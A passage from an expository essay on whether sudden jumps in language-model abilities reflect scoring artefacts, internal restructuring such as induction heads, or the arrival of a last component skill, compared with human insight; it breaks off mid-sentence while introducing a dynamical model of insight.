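Schaeffer himself later found that continuous measures don't make multiple-choice results predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed individual questions through each stage of scoring, using five families of models and twelve sets of questions. On one of the sets, ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about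 90% of the questions. When they counted only the probability on the listed options and rescaled it to sum to one, the share fell to 40%. Converting the result into a Brier score made little difference, and converting it into accuracy weakened the correlation further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. To forecast the score, a researcher has to know how the probability of every wrong option changes with scale, and these changes don't cancel out over many questions. This later result considerably limits the 2023 paper's suggestion that continuous measures would probably give better forecasts.

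### How an average can hide a jump

The critique depends on the assumption that a model's probability of getting each token of a sum right improves smoothly, and the evidence given for this is that loss follows smooth scaling laws. But those laws describe loss averaged over all kinds of text, which Du and colleagues point out is different from the loss on a particular answer.

Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and that the probability a model assigns to those tokens rises abruptly from 0.01 to 0.99. Its loss on them drops from 4.6 to 0.01, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005, too little to notice on a curve with values around 2. If a thousand small skills each arrive abruptly but at different times, the average loss can decline smoothly throughout. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that such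 breakthroughs are frequent while the average loss declines smoothly.

Smooth curves are therefore as hard to interpret as sharp ones, because a nonlinear measure can create a jump and an average can hide one. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. This is good evidence that models do not all gain an ability at the same size. But the models came from many developers and were trained differently, so the overall curve could be gradual even if each model improved abruptly at its own size.

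More recent experiments have looked for jumps that don't depend on pass/fail scoring. Gu and colleagues (2025; also described by Berti and colleagues) trained language models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, they began to learn the facts. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds showed up in the loss, which is continuous. Zhao and colleagues found that training runs still fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure.

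*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point, and infers that the model itself reorganised. Because the measures agree, the changes are unlikely to be an artefact of scoring. The evidence that the model reorganised is weaker, since word length and vocabulary describe the model's output rather than the mechanism that produces it.

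A smooth curve also does not rule out a phase transition in the physicist's sense. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, notes that true discontinuities exist only in infinitely large systems. In a finite system, even a real phase transition appears as a steep but continuous change, and physicists must choose carefully how to plot the data to recognise it. They also need the right quantity to measure, and researchers have not agreed on one for language models.

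Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during training. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends that before claiming emergence, researchers use a continuous score where possible, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove the solved examples, and look for internal changes that come before the visible jump.

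### Sharp scores and restructuring

The critique implies that a sharp rise in exact-match accuracy is not evidence of the restructuring associated with insight, because larger models could produce the rise by using the same method with fewer errors per token. If insight is defined only as an abrupt event, as in the explosion definition, whether it occurred may depend on whether the scoring gives partial credit.

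The problem also affects puzzles for people. An experimenter who records only whether a child has solved the eight-coin problem will see a sudden change from failure to success, even if the child came to the idea of stacking gradually. This objection applies less to Löwe and colleagues' experiment with coloured dots, because each trial needed only one key press.

The critique does not rule out restructuring. Schaeffer and colleagues examined models' outputs, not how the models produced them, and a learner can change its method without any jump in its score. For example, someone who switches from tracing the motion of the gears to counting them represents the puzzle in a new way, but if they were already getting every answer right, their accuracy stays the same.

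## The argument that a jump in training is an internal reorganisation

The argument that a jump in training is an internal reorganisation is strongest when researchers can identify a new mechanism, watch it form during a single training run, and test whether interfering with it changes the ability. The best candidate so far is the induction head, the second of two attention heads that together complete a repeated list.

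### How two heads complete a repeated sequence

Suppose a model has processed the tokens K R T M K and must predict the next one. R is a good guess because it followed K earlier. But an attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing each one with the current token, and nothing about R by itself connects it to K.

A head in an early layer gets around this by adding a label to each token's internal representation, recording which token came just before it:

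| Token | K | R | T | M | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label added by the early head | none | after K | after R | after T | after M |

At the final K, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to the token labelled "after K". That token is R, so the head raises the probability of R as the next token. The induction head depends on the early head's labels, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form one.

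Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this is a general rule, not a memorised table of common word pairs, so it works whatever K and R are. They therefore look for induction heads by giving a model the same string of random tokens twice in a row. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

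### A bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict later text better, with no change to its parameters. They measured it by comparing two places in the same text:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

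The score is an average over many texts, and it is negative if the extra context helps.

In models with more than one layer, the score improved abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before then, the loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 below the loss at token 50. Afterwards, the gap stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training. The model typically gave the right token at most 16% more probability at the later position before the jump, and about 50% more after it. The score is a difference between two losses, so pass/fail marking can't explain the jump.

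Induction heads formed during the same period of training. The overall loss curve also had a small bump there, the only time the loss began to fall faster. Most new abilities affect the loss far too little to show up on that curve. The one-layer model had no bump, formed no induction heads and never learned much from context.

Changes in individual predictions fit the mechanism well. Olsson and colleagues tested the models on the opening of the first Harry Potter book. During the jump, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that appears several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A rule that copies whatever followed a word last time would cause that mistake, while a general improvement in prediction wouldn't.

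None of this proves that the heads cause the ability. At this point in training, a model may be learning to make heads in different layers work together, which could produce both induction heads and other mechanisms that use context. The timing is also known only roughly for the larger models, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each, most at twice the step number of the one before.

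### Moving the jump by changing the architecture

To get better evidence of causation, they changed the design of the transformer so that induction heads could form more easily. An attention head works by comparing a "query", computed from the current token, with a "key" computed from each earlier token. In the altered design, which they call smeared keys, each key also contains some of the previous token's key:

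new key of token j = s × (key of token j) + (1 − s) × (key of token j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In the example above, R's key now contains some of K's key, so a single head can link the final K to R without an earlier head adding labels.

If induction heads produce the jump, smeared keys should cause it in one-layer models and might make it happen sooner in deeper ones. As predicted, one-layer models with smeared keys went through the jump, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models. In both cases, in-context learning improved when the induction heads formed.

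Barez and colleagues explain why the smeared-key experiment is more informative than removing a head from a finished model. Removing a head shows that the finished model relies on it, but not that the ability developed because the head formed. The smeared-key experiment changes when the head forms, and the timing of the ability shifts with it.

However, the experiment covered only one- and two-layer models. Smeared keys also make the previous token available to every other mechanism in the network, so they may help more than induction heads. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that bigger models may well use other mechanisms too.

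### Removing heads from trained models

Their strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, in which they ran a model with one attention head removed and measured what changed. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads from the start of the jump until the end of training.

Standard transformers also have MLP layers, which further process each token's representation after the attention heads have gathered information. Removing induction heads from small models with MLP layers reduced in-context learning as well, but the size of the reduction is harder to interpret. An MLP layer may depend on a head's output, so removing the head can also disrupt the MLP layer. If two heads perform the same function, removing either one makes little difference, and both look unimportant. In one six-layer model, removing a particular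 induction head had the opposite effect on the score, which Olsson and colleagues could not explain.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its full-size models, so its argument about them is less direct. It describes heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-token test but also do more than copy. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the word whose translation should come next. Another handled lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Three or four such examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning induction heads account for.

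The researchers give two further arguments based on small models. They had worked out how the induction heads in a small attention-only model operate from its parameters, so they could deduce without running it that the heads must help with later tokens. They could not do this for models with MLP layers. They also found that their measurements looked much the same from the smallest models to the largest, which suggests that the mechanism is the same. However, they warn that large models sometimes behave very differently from small ones.

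Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence themselves:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Later research gives a reason to take the lower grades for large models seriously. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads can turn into function-vector heads, which come to account for most of a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples. The in-context learning score would not show this change, because it stays at about 0.4 after the jump in both small and large models. Olsson and colleagues also consider their case stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training.

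### Making the heads form sooner or later

In a more recent experiment, *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) changed the training text but not the architecture of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated how much each piece of training text strengthened the induction heads, then retrained the models through the period in which the heads normally form. Leaving out the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form late or only weakly. Repeating those texts made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random texts had little effect.

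In-context learning strengthened and weakened along with the heads. This is interventional evidence from language models trained on ordinary text, with the usual architecture, including MLP layers. But the heads and in-context learning could still share a common cause. The influential texts were highly repetitive, such as computer markup or a repeated meaningless string, and such text could strengthen any mechanism that exploits repetition. Chen, Luo and Pan accept that hidden factors like this are possible.

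They also looked for a batch of text that might have triggered the jump, and found none. The influential texts were spread evenly through the training data, and texts from well before or after the jump worked just as well when moved into the jump window. The heads kept developing even when the program ignored 95% of the texts in that window. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the heads build up steadily until the jump occurs, and that repetitive text makes it happen sooner. Barez and colleagues likewise describe experiments in which many heads gradually became induction-like and only their combined effect changed abruptly.

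### Why the heads take time to form

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives the wait before the jump mathematically for a simplified two-layer transformer. The network reads a list of N items, each followed by its label, is then given one of the items again and must output its label. The items and labels are random vectors, so the network can't memorise the answers and has to find them in the list.

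If each vector has D numbers, the network has 28D² parameters, or 114,688 when D is 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that training uses only 19 dimensions of this parameter space, whatever the size of the network. Every parameter starts at zero, and rotating all the item vectors together leaves their distribution unchanged. Gradient descent can therefore change the parameters only in ways that treat all directions alike, and these changes span 19 dimensions.

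When they trained the network, only three of the 19 quantities became large:

- α makes each label attend to the item just before it.
- β makes the repeated item attend to the label that carries a copy of that item.
- γ sends the label found in this way to the output.

Together they form an induction head. Training only these three, with the other 16 held at zero, gave almost the same learning curve and was slightly faster.

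Muşat and colleagues also proved that the three always emerge in the order γ, β, α, where each counts as having emerged when it reaches one half. At first the network attends to everything about equally, so it can do no better than output an average of the whole list. The correct label is a small part of that average, which is enough for γ to grow, in a time proportional to N. Attending to the right label then becomes useful. But the untrained first layer passes on only a weak signal of which item belongs to which label, so β grows very slowly, in a time proportional to N². Once β and γ are in place, α has a strong gradient and grows quickly.

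For long lists, the total wait is therefore proportional to N², so doubling the list makes the wait about four times as long. Experiments with the simplified network agreed with this. The same learning rule produces both the plateau and the jump, and only how much it changes each quantity varies. A network can thus acquire a new mechanism without any special event in training triggering it.

The proofs require conditions that real language models don't meet. The network starts at exactly zero and learns from the average over all possible data, which removes the random variation of ordinary training. In the proof about timing, only the three quantities can change, and the question is always about the last item on the list. The N² rule therefore shows how a long wait can arise, but it can't predict when a model such as Pythia will form induction heads.

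### Grammar in a model that fills in blanks

The other well-studied case involves BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words hidden from a sentence, using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) examined attention heads that link words according to grammar, which BERT forms without being taught any grammar. If "nests" is hidden in "The bird builds ugly nests", one head might attend to the verb "builds" and another to the adjective "ugly".

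The researchers measured this structure by checking how often the heads' strongest attention fell on the grammatically correct word. They tested the model's grammar separately with pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", counting a pair as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5.

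Between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps, BERT's loss dropped steeply. The grammatical attention rose sharply at the start of this drop, and the grammar scores did the same a little later. This happened at about the same point in all three training runs, which differed only in their random seeds. Both rises were still abrupt when Chen and colleagues replaced the pass/fail measures with continuous ones. They also checked whether the apparent "epiphany" was only the result of the model's parameters changing faster per step during that period. The jumps remained when they plotted the results against the distance the parameters had moved instead of the number of steps.

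The order of events suggests that grammatical attention made the grammar possible, but another result seemed to count against this. Among 25 finished BERT models with different seeds, those with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows:

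| Attention between grammatically linked words | Loss | Grammar | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the sudden rise in grammatical attention nor the later rise in grammar scores appeared. This is good evidence that the internal structure is necessary for the jump. Models can learn some grammar without it, since the penalised models still scored 0.67, well above guessing. Rewarding the structure didn't improve grammar. Chen and colleagues suggest that the jump may only require this attention to reach a certain level, which would also explain why fully trained models with more of it do no better. They acknowledge that the penalty may have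 affected something closely related to the attention pattern instead of the pattern itself.

The penalised models improved early in a different way, starting at around 6,000 steps. They seem to have relied more on words further away in the text and less on the nearest ones. Chen and colleagues call this the alternative strategy and argue that it competes with grammatical attention. When they applied the penalty only briefly at the start of training, the grammatical structure appeared sooner and more strongly after they lifted it, although the benefit to overall performance faded with longer training. When they kept the penalty on until the alternative strategy had taken hold, the sharp rise in grammatical attention never occurred. Models performed worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during the switch to the alternative strategy.

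### Restructuring without an impasse

The formation of the induction head is close to what the Gestalt psychologists meant by restructuring. Early in training, as Barez and colleagues describe it, a model predicts from the frequencies of tokens and gains nothing from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. After the jump, it applies a general rule to sequences it has never seen. It also represents the text differently, because each token now carries information about the one before it, which the later head can use. This is more like a person starting to count the gears than tracing their motion with fewer mistakes.

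The grammar case matches similarly, because heads that follow grammatical links are more general than statistics about which words tend to appear side by side. But the match is looser, because BERT could reach much of the same ability without the new structure, and because nobody has worked out how its heads produce a grammatical judgement in as much detail as for induction heads.

In both cases the change takes place in a single learner, but BERT's jump came at nearly the same time in every run, unlike insights in people. Olsson and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so their results can't show how much the timing of induction heads varies by chance.

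A bigger difference is that neither case involves an impasse. Olsson and colleagues' models never saw the same training text twice, so they didn't repeatedly fail at a particular problem and then solve it. Their loss was also falling before the jump. Gradient descent adjusted the parameters by the same procedure throughout, without having to detect that an approach had failed and look for another. Psychologists who don't count the gear puzzle as an insight task would have to exclude induction heads for the same reason.

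In these experiments, BERT's alternative strategy is the closest parallel to getting stuck. Like the assumption that the coins must lie flat, once adopted it gets in the way of another approach. Some of the children overcame that assumption, but the BERT models that had settled into the alternative strategy never made the sudden change to grammatical attention, even after the penalty was gone.

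## The argument that a jump marks the last component skill

An induction head can't work without the earlier head that labels each token with the one before it. Many other abilities also need several parts at once. Suppose someone gives a language model a news item about a magazine's new editor and asks what the editor's business partner does for a living. The model has to find the editor's name in the news item, then recall who the editor's business partner is and what that partner does. An ability like this can appear suddenly even if every part improved gradually.

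Take an ability that needs five skills, each of which succeeds or fails independently of the others. The ability works only when all five do, so its success rate is the success rate of a single skill raised to the fifth power:

| Success rate of each skill | Success rate of the ability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 |

When each skill improves from 0.5 to 0.7, the ability's success rate rises by 14 percentage points. An equal improvement from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42 points, and a further rise to 0.95 adds 18. Someone who tested only the ability would see a jump from failure to competence, although no skill changed abruptly.

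The formula is the same as for a five-token answer under all-or-nothing marking, but here the multiplication comes from the task rather than the scoring rule. A marker can give credit for four correct digits out of five, which smooths the curve. The business partner's job, however, may be a single word, so a model that identifies the editor but not the partner has no partly correct answer to credit. Scoring the probability of the right word wouldn't help much either, because it stays low until every step works. To see the gradual progress, researchers would have to test each skill separately.

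On this view, a jump can be real and matter to users without any reorganisation inside the model.

### When the slowest part arrives

In a stricter version of the argument, each component skill is either present or absent. The ability then appears when the model acquires the last one, just as a program starts working when someone writes its last missing loop. The model may have had the other skills for a long time, so the timing of the jump doesn't indicate when most of the learning took place.

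Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, describe this with a simple formula. Suppose a network needs n skills, has a probability p of learning each missing skill at any step, and never forgets one. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p is 0.01 and n is 5, the first skill arrives after about 20 steps on average, the fourth after about 128 and the fifth after about 228. For the last 100 steps, the network has four of the five skills and still fails every test of the ability.

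The delay before the ability appears grows much more slowly than the number of skills it requires. A network has an even chance of having everything it needs after 69 steps if it needs one skill, about 270 if it needs ten, and about 495 if it needs a hundred. The probability also rises more slowly with five skills than with one, taking about 286 steps to climb from 10% to 90% instead of about 219. The five-skill curve looks more sudden because it begins with a flat stretch. Each curve is an average over many networks, and in any one network the ability switches on in a single step.

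Okawa and colleagues compared the formula with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They trained it to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small, but the training images covered only four of the eight combinations. Small blue triangles were the missing combination least like the training images. By the fourth pass through the training images, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but its colours were strongly biased towards red until about the tenth. Around the 20th pass, it could draw large blue triangles and small blue circles, which were also missing from the training images. Small blue triangles appeared suddenly around the 40th.

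Part of this suddenness comes from the scoring, because Okawa and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the shape, the colour and the size were right. A score that added them rose more smoothly. Whether an image with two of the three properties right deserves two-thirds of the credit depends on what the user wanted, so the task is harder to separate from the scoring here than with a one-word answer. But the separate scores also show that the model learned colour last, and that this held down the combined score.

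Still, the model could make other shapes blue about 20 passes before it could make small triangles blue, so colour wasn't a single skill that it either had or lacked. During those passes, it seems to have lacked the ability to combine blue with two other properties that rarely or never appeared with it in training.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes an ability whose late appearance is a poor guide to when the learning happened. The paper examined transformers that answer questions by linking two facts. The models succeeded late on facts they had seldom had to combine in training, but their internal route for linking facts had formed early. During the late phase, they gradually began using that route for more facts.

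### Parts of an induction head that wait for one another

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for the components whose absence delays the formation of induction heads. They trained small two-layer transformers on a matching task. The network saw two handwritten characters, each with a label, then saw one of the characters again and had to give its label. The labels changed at random, so the network couldn't memorise them. It first learned to choose between the two labels shown, which made it right half the time, and its accuracy stayed at that level for a while. Then induction heads formed and its accuracy rose to 99.99%.

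The researchers repeated the training while holding some of the network's internal computations at their ideal values from the start. If the rest of the network still went through a plateau and a jump, it must have contained parts that depended on one another. If the loss fell smoothly instead, the researchers had probably isolated a single part.

| What the researchers supplied | What the loss did |
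|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer contributes | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Finding the matching character, including the first layer's work | Smooth fall |
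| The first layer's work and the copying | Nearly smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the jump depends mainly on the labelling in the first layer and the matching and copying in the second. Earlier researchers had suspected that labelling and matching mattered, but often assumed that copying was easy.

A simple calculation explains why three parts that would each improve smoothly alone can produce a jump together. Singh and colleagues used three lists of numbers, but single numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose a network multiplies three adjustable numbers, a, b and c, and the result should be 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to

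(1 − abc) × bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, then bc is only 0.01, and a hardly changes. If b and c were already 1, a would grow about 90 times as fast. When all three have to be learned, they slow each other's growth until they are large enough to speed up together.

This differs from the five-skill example, where each skill improves at its own pace regardless of the others. To see how copying developed in an ordinary run, Singh and colleagues supplied perfect matching at each checkpoint and measured the loss. Copying also improved abruptly, and it improved smoothly only when the network had perfect matching throughout training. So in an ordinary run the parts slowed one another's development and then developed together, much as the attention quantities did in Muşat and colleagues' simplified network, rather than growing steadily until the last one completed the set.

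The induction head forms abruptly because it needs several parts, but those parts also change abruptly. It is therefore a poor example of a jump that hides gradual progress in the parts.

### Supplying a missing part by hand

If an ability is delayed by the lack of one part, supplying that part should make the ability appear sooner. Singh and colleagues' experiments mostly support this, since the remaining parts generally developed much faster when the researchers supplied the others.

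The most obvious candidate, attention to the previous token, did not explain the jump, although it is a standard sign that an induction head is forming. Supplying it in one or several first-layer heads only moved the jump slightly earlier or later, and supplying it in all of them slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of those heads would otherwise have helped with copying.

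A layer trained in one network may not work well in another. Singh and colleagues took the first layer from each of three trained networks and gave it to a new network that had to learn only the second layer. The new network learned much faster when the first layer came from a network that had started from the same random seed. The first layer can store its labels in many ways, and the second layer has to learn how to read them. To avoid this problem, the researchers supplied ideal computations instead of trained parameters in their main experiments. When they supplied the first layer's computation, they also kept its labels separate from the tokens, which made the task a little easier than in ordinary training.

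Which part of the ability is learned last also depends on the data. When the researchers added more kinds of characters, matching became harder to learn but copying did not. When they added more labels, only copying became harder. Both changes delayed the jump.

Supplying what a model is missing can also fail if it comes too late. In one of Okawa and colleagues' experiments, a misleading set of training images led the diffusion model to draw small triangles when it should have drawn small circles. Further training on the missing combinations didn't correct this. Like BERT's alternative strategy, the wrong association interfered with learning the right one. The formula for independent skills leaves out this kind of interference because it treats each skill only as present or absent.

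### Skills that don't combine on their own

The argument so far assumes that an ability appears once all its parts are in place. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested this with questions like the one about the editor. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on invented biographies, so the facts couldn't have been in its earlier training data. Some questions required it to recall facts from training, and others to use facts in the accompanying text. They provided enough examples for a model to score above 90% on familiar kinds of question. If two independent skills each worked 90% of the time, a task that needed both would succeed 81% of the time.

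On questions that needed both, the model scored much lower:

| Training | Familiar patterns | New combinations of familiar relations | Unfamiliar relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| The combined task | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Cheng and colleagues define the combined ability as having both skills, but their results show that having both isn't enough. A model trained directly on the combined task did well on familiar patterns, but its score fell sharply on questions involving relations it had never practised.

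They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a program rewards the correct ones. Models that had learned the two skills separately improved greatly on the combined task, including on unfamiliar relations, while models that had trained only on the combined task gained almost nothing. Among models that started with different sets of skills, only those with both generalised well at every level of difficulty. Both skills were therefore necessary for good generalisation in this experiment, but the model also had to learn to use them together.

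Other experiments also support this argument. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising single skills gave little or no improvement on tasks that chain different skills together, where the model has to turn the output of one skill into a suitable input for the next. Training on whole chains did help, and models trained this way were still about as good at the single skills as models that had practised only those.

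Models can also apply what they learn about combining skills to longer problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%.

The arrangement of the parts matters as well as their number. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Expressions such as A/(B − C/D) were harder to learn than expressions of the same length that begin with the complicated part, because the model has to choose division before it has worked out the divisor. Multiplying the success rates of the separate operations would not capture this difference.

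A plateau can occur even when no basic skill is missing. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer that starts with every one-step skill. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to chain a few steps, up to a critical length. Beyond that length, correct final answers are so rare that the model can learn almost nothing from the reward.

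Defenders of the argument can reply that combining the skills is itself a component skill, and often the last one learned. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because they could blame any failure on that missing skill. Researchers therefore need to test the separate skills before they test the combination. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) does this by checking each new skill on inputs that the model hasn't seen, which distinguishes a failure to learn a skill from a failure to combine it with others. *STaD* (2026) helps models with successive steps of a problem to find where their reasoning first fails. The model may be able to do that step in isolation.

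### The order of skills in ordinary training

An ability that depends on component skills shouldn't appear before they do. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports this order in small transformers, which began to solve some of the harder algebra problems only after learning all the other mechanisms the researchers tracked.

The evidence from larger language models is more mixed. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training, testing them on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of those tasks. One combination was turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. They recorded when each model first reached a fixed level of accuracy on each task. In 54 of 76 cases, the model reached that level on the combined task no earlier than on either of its parts. In 19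 cases it did so before reaching it on one of the parts, and in three before reaching it on both.

These 22 exceptions are evidence against the idea that a combined ability always appears only after its parts. However, a model might solve the combined task in another way, or the separate test of a part might be harder than using that part in the combination. All three of the most extreme exceptions involved giving the first letter of a word, so that test may be odd. The 54 favourable cases are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they include ties, and about 20 checkpoints per model are too few to detect many small differences in timing.

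Liu and colleagues also used tasks with similar internal representations to predict how a model would learn a combined task. The predictions were fairly accurate when based on both simple and combined tasks, but the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points when they were based on simple tasks alone. This suggests that combined tasks share something that their parts lack, which fits the evidence that a model also has to learn how to combine skills.

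### Jumps and gradual growth without a last skill

Theories that involve multiplication don't always predict sudden jumps. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from scaling laws. Some of a model's loss is unavoidable, because people can continue the same text in different ways. The rest falls by about half when both the model and its training data become ten times larger. They prove that after such an increase, their theory guarantees the same performance on pairs of skills as it previously guaranteed on single skills. After another tenfold increase, the same guarantee holds for sets of four.

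If errors are independent, five skills that each work 90% of the time all succeed together 59% of the time. Halving each skill's error rate raises its success rate to 95%, and ten such skills all succeed together 60% of the time. Arora and Goyal's proof doesn't require independent errors, but it does assume that each piece of text calls on a random set of skills.

With 10,000 basic skills there are more than 400 trillion possible sets of four, so a model can't have practised most of them. Even so, Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", because performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale. The same improvement can appear as a sharp rise in performance on one demanding combination of skills and as steady growth in the number of skills the model can combine.

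Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied an invented language whose rules were all known to them. It had a grammar and rules about which words could go together, so that a man could walk but a telephone couldn't. A small transformer learned the grammar in about 100 iterations. At around 1,000 iterations, it went from almost never to almost always matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly. Soon afterwards, it suddenly got better at unscrambling sentences, mainly those that required only the grammar and these matches. The conjunction argument predicts this, although the short delay suggests that the model also had to learn how to apply the rules to unscrambling.

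The model took longer to learn which descriptions suit which nouns. Lubana and colleagues explain this with percolation, the sudden formation of a large connected cluster as someone adds links to a network at random. Imagine a dot for every noun and every description, with a line between two dots if the model has seen them together. If "man" and "lawyer" have both appeared with "stoic", and "man" has also appeared with "tall", a path leads from "lawyer" to "tall". The model can then infer that a lawyer may be tall without having read it. At first the dots form many small groups, but beyond a certain number of lines the groups merge into a large one. That number is roughly

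√(number of nouns × number of descriptions)

With 900 nouns and 18,000 descriptions, the change comes at about 4,000 lines between them, out of 16.2 million possible pairs. Each line is one small fact, and the line that happens to join two large groups is no different from the earlier ones, so the change is abrupt even though there is no last skill to acquire.

The formula also predicts that four times as many descriptions should double the training time before the model begins to generalise, and the results matched this square-root rule. But the training time before the model began to unscramble sentences with descriptions grew as the number of descriptions to the power 1.5, so four times as many descriptions took about eight times as long. When the researchers doubled the number of nouns, that exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for this. Percolation seems to predict when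 the model learns which words belong together, but not when it can use that knowledge in a task.

### A last part and a new way of seeing

Acquiring the last part needed for a solution would count as insight under the explosion definition. It would also explain how someone can be close to solving a puzzle without showing any progress.

The conjunction argument fits restructuring less well. In the five-skill example, acquiring the fifth skill leaves the first four unchanged, and improving any of them always raises the chance of success. In the eight-coin problem, getting better at sliding flat coins doesn't help. People who are stuck don't lack a skill either, since they surely know how to stack coins. They have to drop the assumption that the coins must lie flat, and the argument covers only gaining skills.

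Experimenters could distinguish learning a last component skill from restructuring by testing the component skills before the solution appears. If a person fails until they learn one missing fact or skill, learning it is enough to explain their success, but if they already have everything they need and still fail, something else must change. Cheng and colleagues' model still failed after learning its two skills separately, and reinforcement learning then taught it to use them together. That is closer to restructuring than acquiring a third skill would be, but test scores alone can't show whether the model had come to represent the questions differently.

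## Human insight as a phase transition with warning signs

Some psychologists describe human insight as a phase transition, an idea they borrow from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. They think the old way of seeing a problem has to become unstable before a new one can replace it, and that an observer could detect this instability while the person is still stuck. By contrast, when a jump comes only from gaining a last missing skill, the learner's existing skills can stay as they are.

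In *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025) looked for such warning signs in expert mathematicians working at blackboards. They also wrote a small mathematical model, which is a convenient introduction to the theory.

### A model with two stable states

The model reduces a person's understanding of a problem to a single number, U, which runs from 0 (a complete misconception) to 1 (perfect understanding). Two opposing tendencies change it:

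rate of change of U = γ × innovation − fixedness

Innovation is the drive towards a better idea, and fixedness is the pull of the first one. The number γ (gamma) sets how strongly innovation counts. It is the model's control parameter, a quantity that sets the conditions a system works under, as temperature does for water. In full, the equation is

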